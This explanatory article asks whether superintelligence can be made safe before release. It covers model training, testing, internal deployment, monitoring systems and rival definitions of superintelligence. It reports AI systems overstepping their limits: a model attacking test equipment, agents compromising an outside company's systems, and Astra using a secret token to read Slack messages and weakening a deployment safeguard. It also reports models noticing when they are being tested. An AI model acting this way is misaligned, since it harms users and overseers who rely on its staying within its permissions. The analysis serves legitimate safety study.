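# Superintelligence and whether it can be developed safely before release

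## How a model is trained, used inside the company and released

AI safety researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI system that would greatly exceed the best people in nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, but the leaders of the top AI companies have long predicted one. People had already asked whether a company could build a superintelligence privately and make it safe before anyone outside the company uses it, and the models that the top companies built in 2026 have made the question pressing. Some people think this is the only responsible approach. Others think developers learn to make systems safe by releasing them in steps, and still others think nobody should build a superintelligence before knowing how to control it.

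*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, both hold models far more powerful than any they have released. The report draws on more than two dozen people who know the companies' internal debates. None of these models yet surpasses people in virtually every field, but an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies also use their newest models in their own research, so a model can affect later work well before any customer sees it.

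Most of what happens to a model before its release is hidden from the public. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a partial exception, because the company slowed Astra's development that summer and published its reasons. Astra was then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, and it went through the usual stages.

### Training

A language model starts as a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but isn't yet specialised for any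 task. It has no access to other systems, since it only takes in data and outputs predictions. The project's engineers can access it, and so can anyone who steals the weights, which is why OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The developer gives the model a task, scores its attempt, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People can score the answers, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check them automatically, so the model can practise at enormous scale.

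Many of these tasks need tools, so the model gets a command line, runs code it has written, and sometimes browses the web. This is the first stage at which it can take actions, and the training that should make it behave well is still under way while its abilities grow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ranked the company's largest reinforcement learning runs among its riskiest workloads, alongside internal use, because both can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and networks.

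The reward can also cause problems because it is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model can score well without doing what the developer wants. A model that is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking, and it is a simple case of misalignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking.

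While preparing Astra for release, OpenAI measured something close to reward hacking. It used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI planted a second hidden text in the surrounding test equipment, which the model was not supposed to attack. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI had chosen the problems to tempt the models and had switched off the protections that customers' versions have, so Sol's figure does not show how often it would do this in ordinary use.

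Developers also take precautions in case alignment fails. They run the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no route to the internet or the company's other networks. They also monitor the model's actions, and its reasoning where that is visible, to catch harmful behaviour. At OpenAI, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff get an urgent alert, and the company expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

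Much of this is recent. OpenAI extended monitoring to all such training of its stronger models only after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, during a test in the summer of 2026. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

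### Testing

Developers start testing a model before training ends and alternate between the two until the results satisfy them. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others measure what it tends to do when no one directs it.

A developer may promise in advance to have stated safeguards in place when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI by AI. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

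Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, Astra had built an attack on a hardened web browser in an expert-led assessment. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

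Outsiders may first get access to a model at this stage, though the access is limited. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where other language models generated every tool's responses, so nothing Astra did could affect a real network.

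### Work inside the company

Internal use begins when a developer's staff give the unreleased model real work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment and distinguishes it from development because the system is now performing tasks and producing value, though only for the organisation that made it.

While a model is used only inside the company, fewer people have access to it than after release, but it often has much broader permissions. A customer's copy works through a fixed interface with limited permissions and refuses harmful requests. An internal copy may be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Employees can sometimes rewrite its standing instructions. Kwon and Casper add that, for research, companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any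 request.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, use a wider definition of internal deployment, based on whether a model does privileged tasks (AI research, generating training data, evaluating models, and maintaining the systems used for development). A model that does such work counts as internally deployed even if it is already on sale. The wider definition makes sense because a misaligned model doing these tasks could distort safety research, put weaknesses into code or poison the data that trains its successors, and the danger would be just as great if the model were also on sale.

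After the summer's events, OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before any internal use, then restricted its use for a period before making it available to staff in general as a coding agent. To estimate how Astra would behave in that role, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases for Astra, about one in 1,600, and 73 for Sol as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

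In one of these cases, a user asked why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and Astra took the service's secret access token and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat system. In another, Astra added an exception to a safeguard that allowed software to go live only from the main, reviewed version of the code. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour in coding to overeagerness and a loose reading of instructions. The count deserves some caution because the monitor judged cases by Astra's written reasoning, which showed an awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks.

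Companies accept these risks because the work is very valuable to them. The newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product. He said that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting his own product, but his account is still a reason to doubt that an unreleased model sits unused.

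### Limited release and public release

Releasing a model means giving people outside the company access to it, though not necessarily everyone. When Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it judged the jump in capability too large for general availability. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and said it would use what it learned to guide the release of later models. In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, with additional safeguards, went to everyone else. If a Fable user asks about certain risky subjects, a weaker model answers instead. Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities were also available at first only to a small group of testers.

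After a public release, anyone with an account can use the model and give it access to things such as their files, code or email. The developer normally keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can still monitor the model's use, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. OpenAI, for example, now monitors Astra for misaligned actions whenever a customer's copy uses tools. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives up these controls. It cannot recall the model, and users can remove the safeguards far more easily.

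### What "safe before release" can mean

Closed development is the whole period before release, when a company builds and tests a system without public access and publishes little or no information about it. The claim that closed development can make a system safe may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim of harmless development is that nobody is harmed while the company trains, tests and uses the system. It depends on isolation, monitoring and the security of the weights. The claim could be false even if the company never released anything, which is why OpenAI has its rule for Critical models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

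Assurance in advance is the claim that a developer can show, before releasing a system, that the release will be safe. A system might do no damage during a year of use inside the company and still fail once millions of users, some of them hostile, put it to uses that no tester thought of. Before release, the developer has to rely on tests, which are an imperfect substitute for that experience. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings. In Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that, given this and the short time it had for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

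The remaining claim is that the company can keep the system unreleased for as long as the safety work takes. This depends less on engineering than on money, rivals, the risk of theft and governments. Astra is weak evidence for the claim. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, at some cost, but released the model 27 days after saying that it might be Critical. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would need months or decades of further work. Some employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will put profit first.

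People inside both companies have also discussed never releasing future frontier models to the public and using them only internally. A company that did this would no longer need to show that public release was safe, but development would have to remain harmless indefinitely while the model had access to the company's code, training runs and next model.

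## What researchers mean by superintelligence

Whether a company can make a superintelligence safe before releasing it depends partly on how the word is defined. Everyone who uses it means a system far more capable than people, but definitions differ on whom the system must outperform, at how many tasks, and whether power or control is part of the definition. The same model can therefore meet one definition and fall well short of another.

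### From Good to Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early and influential definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design even better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion".

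Good's definition covers every intellectual activity and compares the machine with the cleverest person at each. It leaves out physical skill, the machine's goals and what it can access or control. The word "all" makes it strict, since a machine that outclassed every scientist but wrote worse novels than the best novelist would not qualify. His argument doesn't require a machine that meets this standard, because one that surpassed people only at designing machines could begin the process he described, perhaps long before it was ultraintelligent.

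The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) loosened the requirement in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that excelled at science but could not deal with people would not qualify. He left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it is made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or laboratory-grown brain tissue.

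Bostrom explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they perform much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest", and distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in under an hour. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that they far outperform any existing mind or institution across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast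 as a person and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than chimpanzees, who would not discover calculus just by thinking faster.

The collective form relaxes the 1998 definition's exclusion of companies. Today's companies still fall short, but a much better organisation of minds could qualify. Once an AI company has a model that can do what people do, it can buy more chips and run the model faster or run far more copies of it. The company might reach the speed or collective form this way without training a new model, whereas the quality form would need a better one.

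The distinction between speed and quality is less clear than it looks. In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) mentioned an earlier version of it, between "weak" superintelligence, roughly a human mind that runs faster, and "strong" superintelligence, which is also qualitatively smarter. *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI*, an email in the debate over his definition, objects that people could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, one step at a time, so with unlimited time they could do everything a superintelligent program does. That is correct but not very reassuring, because people do not have unlimited time, and someone who carries out the steps need not understand what the program is doing.

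### Definitions in the present dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence with current methods, set a similar bar in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review*, an online review, quotes their definition, under which an AI is a superintelligence once it "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". They make an exception for problems that leave little room to improve on people, such as noughts and crosses, where no machine can beat a careful player.

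Yudkowsky and Soares divide mental work into prediction, working out what the world will do, and steering, acting to bring about a chosen outcome. A driver who arrives at the supermarket has steered well if she wanted groceries and badly if she wanted the emergency room. We therefore can't infer a mind's goals from how well it steers, and a superintelligence in their sense could have any goals.

They also describe the AI that worries them as "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much higher standard. A system could outperform every individual person and still not meet it, because humanity as a whole has specialists, libraries and laboratories, and can spend decades on one problem.

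The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition. Its introductory paragraph describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the demand itself contains no definition. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower threshold of outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the Statement's.

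The signatories do not all mean the same thing by superintelligence either. In the press release, the actor Stephen Fry objects that it would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Nothing in the Statement's wording implies this definition by power. A system could outperform everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks and still be under human control, unless some further argument rules this out.

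*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by OpenAI's leaders, defines superintelligence as AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. It suggests that within ten years AI could exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. OpenAI therefore measured superintelligence partly against corporations, which Bostrom had refused to count as superintelligences. The post also predicts "power beyond any technology yet created", which covers a system's effects on the world as well as its skills.

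Researchers disagree about what AGI means, so a definition of superintelligence that starts from AGI is open to the same disagreements. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a much more demanding definition, in which AGI performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people, a level most other researchers would call superintelligence.

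In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without robust ways to align and control them, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reported. What this condition rules out depends on which systems count as superintelligent and on whether internal use counts as deployment, since a company might use such a system internally for a long time before releasing it.

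Microsoft uses the word "superintelligence" in two ways. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the company's AI division, first gives a conventional account, in which AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. He adds that such a system could learn how to learn and would probably keep improving, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would contain it.

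Suleyman instead proposes building what he calls humanist superintelligence, which would tend to specialise in particular domains and have limited autonomy. He describes it as advanced AI that should remain "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". His leading example is a "medical superintelligence" with expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases. He reports that human doctors solve at most about 20% of them.

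A system that excels only at diagnosis would not be a superintelligence as Good, Bostrom, or Yudkowsky and Soares define it, because it lacks breadth. Suleyman sees this narrowness as an advantage because he expects specialised systems to be easier to contain. He may well be right, but if so, a safe medical superintelligence would not be evidence that anyone could make a general one safe.

### A formula for intelligence

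All these definitions rely on words such as "practically every" and "far surpass". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to do without them in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took experts' definitions of human intelligence, extracted a common core (an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments), and expressed each part of it mathematically.

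In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. Nobody tells the agent what its goal is. It has to work that out from the rewards, as an animal does in an experiment. The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

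- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history. A game of chess against a particular opponent is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
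- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment over an unlimited future.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the string itself will do.
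- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in a million. Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally.

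Legg and Hutter designed their measure of intelligence to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A complicated polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but someone who expected 58 would usually be wrong.

The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which actions earned rewards scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, works through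 all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can compute the sum, mainly because K cannot be computed in general. Researchers can find a short program that produces a given output, but to be certain it is the shortest, they would have to check what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones will stop. AIXI is impossible to build for the same reason.

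Legg and Hutter accepted this, arguing that a definition is different from a practical test. They suggested estimating the score by generating environments at random and testing an agent in each. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) pursues this approach and describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The weighting is also open to dispute. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the simplest problems get very high weight and that a problem's complexity doesn't measure its difficulty. Legg and Hutter themselves describe a very complex environment that is trivially easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The choice of reference computer can also change which of two agents scores higher, although Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be small for highly intelligent machines.

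The more serious gap for identifying superintelligence is that the scale has a perfect agent at the top but no mark for human ability. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, and they suspected that people might not do especially well against some learning algorithms. A company therefore could not use the formula to determine whether its newest model has passed the best people.

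### Levels of AGI

Sixteen years later, a group at Google DeepMind that included Legg took a more practical approach. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade how well a system does a task (performance) separately from how many kinds of task it does that well (generality). They compare the system with people who have the relevant skill, so a writing test would compare it only with literate adults.

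| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar models |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
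| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system is rated by the level it reaches on most tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise its rating. The tasks are mental, not physical, and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The best language models of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging because they did most other tasks at that level. A superintelligence might also do things that people cannot do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

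Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a company could privately develop a superintelligence that no outsider had ever used. They also treat a system's autonomy as a choice separate from its ability. Greater ability makes it possible to let a system act alone, but its developer may still decide to use it as a tool or a consultant.

The scheme is less exact than the table suggests. Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. If the best mathematicians may use last year's model, the system has to meet a much higher standard, and that standard will rise with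 every release.

Another criticism is that Morris and colleagues divide AI performance into five grades but call a system's abilities simply "narrow" or "general". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), instead sets out five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a catalogue of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match, because existing tests miss some of them and lack robust comparisons with people. The list of tasks on which the levels depend was therefore still being developed in 2026.

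### One system under each definition

A system like the unreleased version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis might also fail at some ordinary research tasks, as the best models of late 2026 still do. It might misread a routine experiment or overlook the obvious next one.

A system that competent scientists still outdo at some intellectual task would not be ultraintelligent by Good's definition. It would also fail the Future of Life Institute's test of essentially all cognitive tasks, unless its failures were very rare. Bostrom's "practically every field" leaves more room for gaps, but he lists scientific creativity, and research is a large part of that, so gaps in research would count against the system. A system that failed only at a few odd puzzles could meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's.

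Yudkowsky and Soares's two comparisons give different results for this system. It outdid humanity collectively on one problem by proving a hypothesis that the whole mathematical profession had failed to prove. But it doesn't exceed every human at almost every mental task, since a good doctoral student might be better at planning an experiment. A machine can therefore overtake humanity on particular problems before it overtakes every individual, though one might expect the opposite order.

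Under the looser definitions, whether the system qualifies depends on what is counted. It could meet Hardin's standard of "most cognitive tasks" if half the list came from mathematics and programming, but not if the list came from hospitals, schools and courtrooms. OpenAI's 2023 description is easier to satisfy because it mentions expert skill in most domains, not superiority to everyone. Whether the system also does the work of a large corporation depends on how many copies its owner can afford to run, so the owner could meet that part of the description by buying computers, without making the system any better at research.

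In one of Suleyman's uses of the word, a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis is not a superintelligence, because it is not far beyond people at all tasks. But he also uses the word for single fields, and if a system that diagnoses at an expert level can be a medical superintelligence, this machine is surely a mathematical one. Whether it is a humanist superintelligence depends on whether people can control it, which we can't learn from the proof.

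Some invented figures show how much the missing pass mark matters for the levels. Suppose the system matches the median skilled adult on 95% of tasks, performs among the top 10% on 80%, and beats everyone on 15%. It is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 90% of tasks, and an Expert AGI if the pass mark is 80%. It is not a superintelligence at any plausible pass mark, though it reaches Level 5 in parts of mathematics.

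Legg and Hutter's formula cannot be used to determine whether a system is superintelligent, because nobody can compute the score and there is no human score to compare it with. The formula also gives more weight to tasks that shorter programs can describe, which might make some of the weights strange. A program that states the Riemann hypothesis and checks proposed proofs can be fairly short, however hard a proof is to find. Describing a laboratory with unreliable equipment and busy colleagues probably takes a far longer program. The formula would then give much more weight to proving the hypothesis than to ordinary laboratory research, although a company that wanted to automate its research would care about both.

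A mathematician chose the problem and worked with the model, so the proof shows what the two could do together. All the definitions concern the system alone, so a developer testing for superintelligence would have to separate the system's contribution from the user's.

### Objections to the concept

Many critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have in very large amounts. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI ability cannot be measured on a single scale. Even a highly capable system may fail at tasks that look obvious to people, so such a failure does not show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent score on an IQ test does not show that a system can do anything else well.

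People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which is why psychologists speak of a general factor, g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without using this research. It also cites the AI researcher François Chollet's objection that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. A person who can prove deep theorems can usually plan a simple experiment too, but a machine that can do the first has to be tested separately on the second.

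Yudkowsky and Soares reply that intelligence can be a useful concept even if intelligent things work differently inside. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common internally, but all turn another form of energy into motion.

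Another answer to the objection does not assume a single scale. A system that beats every person at every task is ahead however the tasks are weighted. The weights matter only while a system is ahead at some tasks and behind at others, as systems were in late 2026. The objection therefore does little to undermine the idea of a superintelligence, but it gives good reason to doubt anyone who claims to measure how close one is.

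Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, objects that all intelligence is specialised, including ours, and that we think our own is general only because we rarely notice the problems we cannot solve. Legg and Hutter partly agree, since they describe much of the human brain as "quite specialised" for processing information from the senses.

Most definitions of superintelligence require a mind that does better than people at the things people do, not one that can solve every possible problem. In the passages that *Book Review* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. An octopus may be better than a person at controlling eight arms, but people can predict and steer in many more domains, so they are more general thinkers. A machine could be more general than people in the same sense and still have blind spots.

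LeCun's point does count against quickly inferring broad success from narrow success. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that AI is already superhuman at chess and find it natural to ask what will happen when it is superhuman at everything. *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* objects that they assume AI will get from one to the other and offer no analysis of what machines can do. The objection is a fair criticism of their forecast, but it doesn't affect the definition of superintelligence, because people can define something clearly without knowing whether anyone will build it.

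Critics have also argued that being better than people at tasks is different from having power over them. *The mistake of conflating intelligence* argues that tying intelligence to power would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, while tying it to abstract reasoning would require us to explain why "the physicists are not running the world". The essay accepts that an AI could seek power and have a politician's skills and drives, but denies that such skills come automatically with excellence in science and technology.

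This is a good objection to any definition based only on scientific and technical work. It is weaker against Bostrom's definition, which requires social skills, and against that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who count persuasion and strategy as forms of steering. A machine far better at politics than any politician would be hard to compare with a physicist.

A highly skilled AI system can still have little power. In a sandbox, it is like a brilliant strategist in a locked room, who can do little without allies, money or a telephone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a related point about society, arguing that a technology must not only be general to transform an economy but also keep improving, spread widely and lead to other inventions. Researchers disagree about how much a very capable system could obtain of what its developer had not given it.

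### What turns on the choice

The definitions set thresholds that a system would cross at different times. Superiority at most tasks comes before superiority at essentially all of them, and a company could test for either in private if there were an agreed set of tasks. A system would probably surpass humanity as a whole later, except in feats such as the Riemann proof. That threshold would also be much harder to test, because researchers cannot give humanity as a whole the same test.

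Power has no fixed place in this order. A system that still failed at many tasks could have a great deal of power if its developer let it write code, start training runs and manage other systems, while a much more capable but isolated system might have almost none. The developer controls those permissions, at least at first, so a system's power could change suddenly without any change in the model. Power is also difficult to measure in advance, because a test of what a system would do with real power has to either simulate that power or grant it.

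A rule that applied only to superintelligence would therefore take effect earlier or later depending on how it defined the term. Under Good's definition, a developer could truthfully say its system was not superintelligent as long as people were still better at some intellectual task, even if the system could already break into well-defended computers or run most of the company's research. OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra because of its cybersecurity abilities alone, without relying on any definition of superintelligence.

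Some definitions also settle in advance whether a superintelligence can be made safe, and only a definition based on ability leaves that question open. Fry defines superintelligence as a power that nobody can control, so no amount of work before release could make it safe. Microsoft's humanist version is controllable by definition, so a system that escaped control would not count as one.

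## The case for building it in a closed laboratory

In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had recently left his post as OpenAI's chief scientist, founded a company that planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. He and his two co-founders named it Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). They call their plan a "straight shot" because it goes directly to the goal, with no products on the way. SSI has never set out its reasoning in full, but the best case for such a plan, which also draws on older arguments, has four premises:

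1. Selling products puts a company under pressure to hurry.
2. Publishing or releasing an advance helps careless rivals.
3. Outsiders cannot misuse a system that they cannot use.
4. One small team that works on safety and capability together has the best chance of solving both.

The company should therefore release nothing until its system is safe.

### How much each premise supports

Developers are under pressure to hurry largely because of how they earn money. According to a passage on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), they spend enormous sums on training a frontier model and recover much of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. A safety team that wants another month of tests is therefore asking its employer to give up some of the model's most profitable weeks, a choice that a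 company with no customers doesn't face.

Rivals can learn from a release even if the developer publishes nothing about its methods. Sutskever made this point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). If one company released an AI that learned as well as a person does, he said, others would know that "something different is possible" and would start trying to work out how it worked.

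The premise about misuse is true almost by definition, provided nobody steals the weights. But it is narrow, because the company's own staff could still misuse the system, and the system could do harm on its own.

The argument depends most on the premise about the small team. The other premises are reasons to keep a system private, but only this one is a reason to expect that the system will ever become safe. If it is false, the company will either wait forever or release something unsafe.

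Sutskever's best argument for building superintelligence in a closed laboratory concerns generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He thinks today's models generalise far worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100 hours. He suspects alignment is difficult for the same reason. A model may learn to respect human values only in situations like those in its training. If so, one discovery about generalisation could make a system both more capable and more reliably aligned, and it would make little sense to give the two problems to separate teams.

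This is plausible, but a system that generalises well will carry whatever it has learned into new situations, and that could include a bad goal. If training has taught it to please whoever grades its work, better generalisation might only make it please graders more consistently.

Sutskever also argues that a small team can have enough computing power for the research. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, ran on two graphics chips. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used no more than 64 chips of that era in any one experiment, which he estimates is equal to about two of today's. He believes that AI now has more companies than ideas, and that a team with a good idea doesn't need the largest computer to prove it.

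These examples are better evidence for small teams than for secret ones. The inventors of AlexNet and the transformer published their work. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed. A closed laboratory with 50 ideas has to do that testing by itself to find out which of them could become the next standard design.

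### What to keep secret

Nick Bostrom examined the trade-off between secrecy and sharing in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separately considered several kinds of openness, including about source code, scientific results, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, but was more worried about the period in which advanced AI arrives.

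A developer that is well ahead at that point can stay in front even if it uses a safety method that slows its work or limits its system's performance. With a nine-month lead, for example, it can spend six months on such a method. If everyone shares code and results, the leading developers will be close together, and one that stops to be careful may be overtaken.

Bostrom's argument supports secrecy about code and science, and possibly about capabilities. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long term. A careless rival becomes less dangerous if it copies a safety method. He also saw that openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself, so secrecy has a drawback even when the group is careful.

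A company that followed Bostrom would therefore keep its capability research private and publish its safety research. It can only do this if it can tell the two apart. But if Sutskever is right about generalisation, the most important safety discovery would also be the most important capability discovery.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The hope that a small, careful group could build superintelligence is older than any of today's leading AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and its early plan was to build a "friendly AI", a self-improving system whose goals would remain good for people. He came to believe that such a system could become enormously powerful very quickly. The first project to succeed might then settle the outcome for everyone, so it mattered a great deal that this project be careful.

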